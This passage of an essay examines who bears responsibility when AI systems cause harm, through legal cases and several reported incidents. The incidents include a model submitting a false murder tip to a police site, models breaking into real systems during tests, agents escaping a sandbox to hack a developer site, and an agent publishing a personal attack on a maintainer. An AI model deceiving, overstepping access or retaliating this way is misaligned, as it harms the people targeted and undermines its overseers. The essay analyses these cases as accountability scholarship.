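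A doctor who must approve an AI system's readings could end up in the same position. Sarma describes how this might happen gradually. AI produces work faster, so managers raise the number of cases each professional must check, and professionals start to look for surface signs of quality instead of judging each case. If the AI misses a tumour and the doctor approves the reading, the record will show the approval but not the pace the hospital set. Nguyen and colleagues call a related arrangement nominal responsibility, in which someone is formally responsible for a system but has no authority to intervene.

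Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, studied how people feel in this position. They had 274 participants oversee a delivery drone in ten short videos. In each video, the drone ran into trouble, such as bad weather, and six possible actions appeared. Participants had seven seconds to choose one or reject them all. Depending on the group, a simulated AI system left all six actions available or greyed out the unsafe-looking ones until four, two or one remained.

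Participants with only one possible action felt less responsible for a crash than those with two, four or six. They also felt they had caused it less and understood the situation less. Having more than two options made no significant further difference. Participants with one option also chose faster and crashed less often in the first nine videos, because their only option was the right one. Cutting the options from six to two did not significantly improve accuracy.

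The paper is inconsistent about whether the restriction changed how much responsibility people assigned to the AI. Its abstract reports no change, but its results include a significant difference between the group with one option and the group with six.

The tenth video complicates the interpretation. Participants with six options felt more responsible for the crash than those with one when asked immediately afterwards, even though every action led to a crash. They may have been thinking of earlier crashes that they had caused, but having a choice may also make people feel responsible even when none of the options would help. Faas and colleagues warn that designers could exploit this by offering overseers choices that make no difference. This would create an effective crumple zone, because the overseers would accept the blame.

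The experiment measured feelings of responsibility, which can be too strong or too weak. To decide whether the doctor deserves blame for the missed tumour, it is more useful to ask whether she had time to examine the scan, whether she could see what the system had missed, and whether the hospital would have let her overrule it. If the answer to any of these is no, whoever arranged her work is at least partly responsible.

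### A false tip about a murder

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 make up example tasks and carry them out on randomly selected webpages. One of the pages belonged to a Philadelphia police site that collects information about unsolved murders. *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (Anderson, 2026) reports that the model filled in a form indicating that it might have information about one of the cases, although it had none. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) reports that Anthropic told the police on 7 October, 81 days later. The company published a report that week.

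Anthropic had most of the control. It built the model, set the task, gave the model access to live websites and could have stopped it. But nobody there chose the police site or told the model to claim knowledge of a murder. The police controlled only their own form. Anthropic was both the developer and the user, so there was no second company to share the responsibility with or pass it to.

Anthropic could not have predicted this tip, which would be enough to excuse it on a strict reading of Matthias's first premise. But the kind of harm was much easier to predict. Suppose that only one webpage in a thousand has a form where a false entry could waste an emergency service's time or distress someone. A test that visits 10,000 random pages would reach about ten such pages, and the chance of reaching none is less than one in 20,000. A company that lets a model act on random pages should therefore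 expect it to reach some where a false entry matters. Anthropic could have used copies of the pages or blocked the model from submitting forms.

The model is a poor candidate for responsibility. We can call its false statement a fault in its behaviour, but the model could not compensate anyone or take part in the police's inquiries. Giving it legal personhood would have added nothing, since everyone knew which company to ask.

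Anthropic answered late, but it explained the incident to the police and the public and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. These steps do much to close three of Santoni de Sio and Mecacci's gaps. Blame does not need a new theory of responsibility in this case, because failing to take an obvious precaution is ordinary carelessness. The tip ended up as spam, but the police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable" and said that such cases involve "real victims, grieving families", as Associated Press' *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports. On Kiener's view, the victim's family could also demand an answer, because false tips are kept out of murder cases partly to protect people like them.

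Control was more divided in another set of incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that some of Anthropic's most powerful models gained unauthorized access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. A misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. Each organization might say it had relied on the other, and gaps in active responsibility usually arise this way. The organizations could have closed this gap by naming one person to check the connection before each test.

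Anthropic judged the models' actions misaligned but narrow in scope, since they kept to the exercises they had been given and sometimes tried to stop. Claude Mythos 5 still attacked when Anthropic altered one transcript to make it clearer that the situation was real, which weakens the excuse that the models took the targets for part of a simulation. Developers who know this cannot rely on a model to notice that a test has reached the outside world. The disclosure also gave Anthropic a reason to search its other tests for similar accidents, more than two months before it told the Philadelphia police about the tip.

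In both cases people at least knew whom to ask, unlike in a case that Nguyen and colleagues describe. An agent running on OpenClaw, a free AI agent program, proposed a change to matplotlib, a widely used charting library. When a volunteer maintainer rejected it, the agent wrote and published a personal attack on him. The agent had its own blog and accounts under a human-seeming identity, in keeping with an OpenClaw template that reads "You're not a chatbot. You're becoming someone." Nobody could identify its operator for more than a week. The maintainer estimated that about a quarter of the online comments he saw sided with the agent.

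Nguyen and colleagues use this case to illustrate what they call constitutive unaccountability, in which nobody can achieve accountability "regardless of effort". They mean that no effort will succeed while the arrangement of people, systems and institutions stays the same. This claim is much weaker than it sounds, because people can change the arrangement. Somebody set up the agent and could have supervised it or switched it off. If the platforms it used had required every agent's account to name a human operator, the maintainer could have demanded an explanation on the first day.

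## How courts, regulators and professions assign responsibility

Courts must decide cases even when philosophers disagree about responsibility gaps. If the family of the patient with the missed tumour sues the hospital and the software company, a judge has to decide whether either must pay. So far, lawmakers and judges have agreed most readily that the AI system itself will not be held responsible for the harm.

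### The excuse that California removed

California's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, enacted as AB 316, has been in force since January 2026. Under this law, defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly harmed someone may not argue that the system "autonomously caused the harm".

The statute removes a defence but does not make anyone liable. In an ordinary negligence claim, the family would still have to show that someone was careless and that this led to the death. The hospital and the developer could still present evidence about causation, for example that the tumour was already incurable on the day of the scan. They could also blame each other, because the statute allows evidence about the fault of "any other person or entity". A model is presumably neither, so a jury could divide the blame between the hospital and the developer but could not assign a share to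 the software, which has no money. If everyone took reasonable care, the family would probably lose, as it would have before 2026.

Defendants can still argue that they could not have foreseen the harm, which could restore much of the old excuse. If a company's agent deletes a customer's records, the company cannot plead that the agent acted on its own, but it can call an expert to testify that no reasonable test would have revealed the behaviour. Matthias's argument for a responsibility gap moves from the first claim to the second. The statute will achieve little if judges ask whether the company could have foreseen this exact deletion. However, negligence law usually requires only that the general kind of harm be foreseeable, and any company that sells agents with access to records can foresee that one may delete some.

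### Who enters the website

The AI company Perplexity makes a browser, Comet, whose assistant can shop for its user. Amazon told Perplexity to keep the assistant off its site. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026) describes how Perplexity kept sending the assistant there and got around Amazon's block by not identifying it. Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US hacking law, which forbids intentionally accessing a computer without authorization.

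An earlier case seemed to favour Amazon. In 2016, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, decided a dispute between Facebook and a company called Power Ventures. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that under this decision a website may shut out another company even if users have given that company their passwords, and the company breaks the law if it keeps accessing the site after a formal warning. A district court accordingly ordered Perplexity to stop. On 4 August 2026, the Ninth Circuit lifted the order. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) calls this the first ruling by a federal appeals court on how the hacking law applies to AI agents.

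According to *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026), the court reasoned that Perplexity had not accessed Amazon's computers, because its customers did so through their own. Nor had the assistant accessed them, because the law applies to "whoever" gains access, and the assistant, however advanced, "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". The judges also invoked the rule that courts read unclear criminal laws in the defendant's favour, since they feared that Amazon's theory could make it a crime to use an agent to buy toilet paper.

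The result is in tension with that worry, because if the customer does the accessing, a customer who knows that Amazon forbids agents may be more exposed to a lawsuit than before. The law professor Eric Goldman, commenting on the same page, asks whether Amazon could now sue Perplexity's users. A footnote in the opinion confirms that Amazon may still restrict them through its terms of service. Goldman also expects courts to look closely at how much a software company helps its customers, because at some point, which nobody can yet identify, the company will count as the one accessing the site.

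The ruling is narrow. It concerns a temporary order and the meaning of "access" in the hacking law and its California counterpart. The judges expressly left open whether Perplexity could be liable in tort for what its assistant does.

### Laws that require intent

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of an isolated test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Techdirt reports a general view that probably nobody broke the hacking law, partly because it requires intentional access and no human decided to break in. Perplexity's customers, by contrast, wanted its assistant to enter Amazon's site.

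If an employee had done the same thing, prosecutors could have pointed to a person who meant to do it. Here, only the software made anything like a decision. Judge John Hinderaker asked at the Perplexity hearing, according to Stockopedia, "Does an AI agent ever have intent?" He added that Congress's 1986 law was "not really built" to consider AI. Even if an agent can have intent, that would not help prosecutors much, because the Ninth Circuit has since decided that the agent is not a person to whom the law applies.

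Some people have compared OpenAI with Robert Morris, who released a self-copying program in 1988 that disabled part of the early internet. Morris had not meant to cause the damage, but an appeals court upheld his conviction because he had meant the program to enter computers he had no right to use. OpenAI's engineers apparently did not intend any unauthorized access.

Requiring intent rightly keeps people from going to prison for accidents, but it also favours anyone who gives a vague goal and avoids looking at the method, as the participants in the die-roll experiments did. Someone who tells an agent to find out a competitor's prices, whatever it takes, may receive stolen data without intending any particular break-in. American courts sometimes treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge, but prosecutors must then show that the person believed a crime was highly likely.

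One remedy would be to punish recklessness, such as running an agent with hacking skills despite a known and serious risk that it will escape. Zweifel-Keegan reports in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem* that the law professor Paul Ohm told a Senate hearing in the autumn that hacking laws are poorly suited to extending liability to the actions of agents. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* describes senators of both parties calling for civil and criminal liability for makers and users of advanced models. Without waiting for a new criminal law, a victim such as Hugging Face could sue for negligence, which requires no intent, and in California OpenAI could not use its agents' autonomy as a defense.

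### Google's own words

Some AI systems harm people through what they write. In January 2026, Google's autocomplete suggested the word *Betrugsmasche* ("scam") for a search on the German publisher Verlagshaus24. The resulting AI overview began "Yes" and stated that the publisher was known for dubious business practices. It also linked Verlagshaus24 to unrelated companies, and the first source it cited was a law firm's article that did not mention the publisher.

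On 28 May, in a judgment that newspapers reported in June, a Munich regional court, LG München I (2026), ordered Google to stop making most of these claims or face a fine of up to €250,000 for each repetition. Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, explains why this was new. German courts had treated search engines as indirect contributors to a harm, liable only after someone told them of an obvious violation. The Munich judges treated Google as directly responsible, for several reasons:

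- The overview answered the question in its own words, under its own headings, and added advice on what readers should do.
- It made claims that none of the linked pages contained.
- Only Google could influence the algorithms that produced it.
- Earlier rulings protected search engines because people cannot use the internet without them, but people can manage without AI overviews.
- The publishers could not sue the linked websites, which had never made the claims, so shielding Google could have left them with no one to sue.

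In the German case involving Google, the judges treated the prospect of a responsibility gap as a reason to hold somebody responsible. Philosophers usually ask first whether anyone meets the conditions for responsibility, and conclude that there is a gap if no one does. The court could more easily start from the gap because it was deciding about an injunction, which under German law does not require fault. Nobody had to show that Google was careless, and Google did not have to pay damages.

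Google argued that users know not to trust AI blindly and can check the links. The judges replied that a speaker remains liable for a false statement even if readers could look it up. German press law already applies this principle to front-page headlines, because many people read no further. The judges also pointed out that the overview gave no sign of being unreliable, and that it would be much less useful if everyone had to check every link. This last argument also applies to a developer that sells diagnostic software on the promise of less work for radiologists. After a missed tumour, the developer is in a weak position to argue that the radiologist should have repeated the work.

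The court gave Google's freedom of expression relatively little weight because an algorithm had produced the overview, which did not express anybody's conviction. The judges held that the words were Google's own, even though nobody at Google believed them. Sparrow and Flenady argued that a machine's assertions need a person to accept responsibility for them. They might welcome this ruling, although Google had not accepted responsibility for the overview.

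The publishers won only part of their case. PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* notes that they failed to prove one claim false, and that another appeared in neither overview. The judges did not decide whether Google would have been liable before anyone complained, because the publishers had complained on 2 February and a similar text still appeared on 10 February. *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers* (Connor, 2026) reports that Google said it would appeal.

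### Employee or instrument

The security expert Bruce Schneier would go further than the Munich court. In *AI and Liability* (2026), he argues that the law should treat AI agents as agents of whoever deploys them, just like human staff. A company that hired people to write its summaries would be liable for their mistakes. If it could avoid that liability by using software, it would have a reason to replace careful staff with software that makes more mistakes. Air Canada tried to avoid liability in this way in a case decided in 2024, after its chatbot promised a passenger a discount that the airline later refused. The airline argued that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". A Canadian tribunal disagreed and held the airline responsible for what its chatbot told customers, as it would be for the rest of its website.

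A person or company has to answer for an AI system whether one calls it an agent, as Schneier does, or a tool, as the Ninth Circuit does, but the choice affects what a victim must prove. Judge Eric Tung made a similar point at the Perplexity hearing when he remarked that "much of this case turns on the proper analogy". Employers generally pay for harm that their employees carelessly cause at work, even if the employer chose and supervised them well. The owner of a tool generally pays only if the owner was careless. Suppose the liver system misses a tumour that any competent radiologist would have seen. The hospital pays if courts treat the system like an employee, but if they treat it as a tool, the family has to show that the hospital made a mistake in choosing or using it.

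Schneier's incentive argument is persuasive, but comparing an AI system with staff is difficult when its mistakes differ from a person's. Imagine software that misses five obvious tumours a year and finds 50 faint ones that radiologists would overlook. A court that measured it against a competent radiologist would find the five misses careless and give the hospital no credit for the other 50 patients. If paying damages led the hospital to give up the software, more people would die. The hospital could reduce this problem by having a radiologist look for obvious tumours, which people do well.

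### Two statements by one regulator

In September 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, accused the writing service Rytr of giving customers the means to deceive. Rytr's review tool invented specific details unrelated to what the customer had typed, and a subscriber paying $29 a month could generate unlimited reviews.

Ferguson (2024), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, objected that the Rytr complaint did not identify a single published review that the tool had written. He argued that an honest customer could use the tool for a first draft and delete anything wrong, and that makers of pencils, printers and billboards are not prosecuted when people use their products to deceive. Ferguson accepted that a company can be liable for supplying a product with both lawful and unlawful uses, but only if it knows, or has reason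 to know, that the customer will use it to break the law. For example, a court held a clockmaker liable because it knew that a firm using its famous trademark was deceiving buyers and did nothing to stop it. In December 2025, when Ferguson was chairman, the FTC voted 2–0 to set the Rytr order aside.

Zweifel-Keegan reports that at a Reuters event on 25 September 2026, after the hacking incidents, Ferguson criticized companies for describing agents as if they were people, which he saw as an attempt to avoid liability. He said that if someone tells a tool to do something and it does it, nobody would ask "what do we do about the tool?" The FTC has since opened an investigation into OpenAI and Anthropic, among others.

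Ferguson held the user of a tool responsible in both cases. In the Rytr case, the users were customers. In the hacking incidents, OpenAI and Anthropic were running their own agents, which made them users as well as makers, so he could hold them responsible without contradicting what he wrote in 2024.

Ferguson's remark fits less well when a tool does something nobody requested. OpenAI had not asked its agents to attack Hugging Face, and a hotel guest who types "nice hotel, good breakfast" has not asked for a rooftop pool. If OpenAI is responsible for an unrequested attack, it is unclear why Rytr should not be responsible for unrequested details. Ferguson could reply that an invented pool harms nobody until the customer publishes the review, which gives the customer a chance to remove it, whereas an agent's attack does its damage at once. That difference disappears if the writing tool posts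 its reviews automatically. Ferguson's two statements therefore do not settle who is responsible when a company sells an agent that does something neither the company nor the customer wanted.

### What a claimant must prove in Europe

A revised Product Liability Directive replaces the EU's 1985 rules for products that come onto the market after 9 December 2026. It makes clear that software, including AI systems that run in the cloud, is a product. An injured person can claim compensation from the manufacturer without showing that it was careless. The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognized psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of private data. It does not cover damage to reputation, and companies cannot claim under it, so it would not have helped the Munich publishers.

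The family of the patient with the missed tumour would have to prove three things. In some circumstances, a court must presume one of them unless the manufacturer shows otherwise:

| What the family must prove | When a court presumes it |
|---|---|
| The software was defective | The manufacturer fails to disclose evidence that it has to disclose, the software breaks mandatory safety rules, or it obviously malfunctioned in normal use |
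| The patient suffered harm of a kind the directive covers | Never |
| The defect caused the harm | The software was defective and such defects typically cause this kind of harm |

A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires. One missed tumour does not show that the software is defective. If the developer told hospitals that it is wrong on one scan in ten, nobody was entitled to expect it to be right every time. The family would have a much better case if the patient had cirrhosis and, as in the earlier example, the software was right on only 54 percent of such patients while its instructions gave only the overall figure of 90 percent.

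To find that out, the family needs the developer's test results. Once they have presented enough evidence to make their claim plausible, a court can order the developer to disclose the results in a form they can understand. If the technology's complexity still makes the case excessively difficult to prove, the family need only show that a defect, or its link to the death, is likely. The manufacturer therefore bears some of the burden of the technology's opacity, which is fairer than leaving it with the patient.

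The directive also requires courts to consider a machine's ability to keep learning when they decide whether it is defective. A manufacturer that still controls the updates cannot avoid liability by showing that the defect appeared after the sale. But a manufacturer can avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, unless the country concerned has excluded this defence. The manufacturer of Matthias's unpredictable machine could therefore still avoid liability, but not merely by showing that its own engineers had missed the defect.

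None of this applies to the doctor or the hospital, who only used the software. Claims against them still depend on national law and usually on fault. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to make such claims easier when AI is involved, but abandoned it in 2025.

### Whoever signs

Professions have mostly kept their old rule that whoever signs a piece of work is responsible for it. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 New York case, a lawyer used ChatGPT for research, and it invented several court decisions. A colleague signed the court filing that cited them without checking that they were real. The judge fined both lawyers and their firm $5,000, even though the colleague had never used ChatGPT. The judge saw nothing wrong with using reliable AI for help, but lawyers must make sure their filings are accurate. Both lawyers had also stood by the invented cases after the court questioned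 them, which made the penalty easier to justify.

In a case before the English High Court in June 2025, 18 of the 45 decisions a solicitor had cited did not exist. The client had done the research with AI tools, and the solicitor had relied on it. The court referred the solicitor to his regulator and warned that lawyers who put false material before a court risk prosecution for contempt.

The rule is fair in these cases because a lawyer can look up a citation in a minute or two. But a radiologist approving a system's reading of a liver scan may look carefully, agree with the system and still be wrong. If the hospital gives her no time to look, the rule makes her one of Elish's moral crumple zones. Even where checking is easy, penalties have not stopped invented material from reaching courts. The researcher Damien Charlotin had collected hundreds of such cases by the end of 2025.

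A few scientific papers named ChatGPT as an author in late 2022 and early 2023. *Nature* responded in January 2023 that it would not accept a language model as an author, because authors are accountable for their work and a model cannot be. The Committee on Publication Ethics, which advises journals, agreed and added that a model cannot declare conflicts of interest or sign a copyright agreement.

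The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors requires every author to have contributed substantially to the work, helped write or revise it, approved the final version and agreed to answer for it. A model may now meet the first two conditions, but it cannot answer for the work. Authorship has traditionally combined credit for a discovery with responsibility for the paper, and AI separates the two. The 3SUM paper, for example, names only Alman and Vassilevska Williams as authors and credits Claude separately by stating what it did. The two researchers could promise to answer for the paper because they had checked the proof. A scientist who signs an AI-written proof they cannot follow has much less basis for that promise, unless a proof checker has verified the result.

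### When courts presume the computer is right

In the British Post Office case, courts treated a computer's output as authoritative and expected defendants to disprove it. From 1999, the Post Office introduced Horizon, an accounting system built by the company now known as Fujitsu, in thousands of branches. When Horizon showed a shortfall at a branch, the Post Office demanded the money from the subpostmaster who ran it. It prosecuted hundreds of subpostmasters for theft, fraud or false accounting. More than 900 people were convicted, including in cases brought by other authorities, and some went to prison. Horizon did not use AI, but it was as opaque to subpostmasters as an AI system would have been.

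Until 2000, anyone who wanted to use a computer record as evidence in an English criminal court had to show that the computer had been working properly. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, thought this burdened prosecutors and served little purpose, and Parliament voted in 1999 to repeal the requirement. Courts then returned to an older presumption that a machine was working properly unless there was evidence otherwise. That presumption developed for devices such as traffic lights and speedometers, whose faults are usually easy to notice.

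In theory, a subpostmaster could defeat the presumption by producing evidence of a fault. But the Post Office and Fujitsu held the error records, and the Post Office repeatedly failed to disclose them. It also told many subpostmasters that nobody else was having such problems, so they did not know that others could have supported their account. In 2019, a High Court judge found that bugs in Horizon had created false shortfalls and that Fujitsu's staff could change branch accounts remotely. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, and Parliament quashed most of the remaining ones by statute in 2024.

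Even a very reliable system can be wrong in a large share of its accusations. Suppose 10,000 branches balance their accounts every week, and the software invents a shortfall only once in 10,000 times. It is right 99.99 percent of the time but still produces 52 false shortfalls a year. If 50 subpostmasters a year really steal, about half of the people the software flags are innocent. A court that hears only the 99.99 percent figure will convict many of those innocent people. Using the liver system's overall accuracy to settle a disagreement with the doctor is the same mistake, but the doctor can order a biopsy, while the subpostmaster had no independent record to check.

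In January 2025, the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on whether to change the presumption. It suggested distinguishing simple, routine records, such as text messages and breathalyser readings, from evidence generated by complex software. The presumption was still in force when the consultation closed that April. Restoring the rule from before 2000 would not be enough, because prosecutors often met it with a routine certificate that the computer had been working. A better rule would require whoever relies on the software to disclose its known faults, its error records and who could alter its data. The EU's new directive already imposes a similar duty on manufacturers in compensation claims, where the stakes are much lower than prison.
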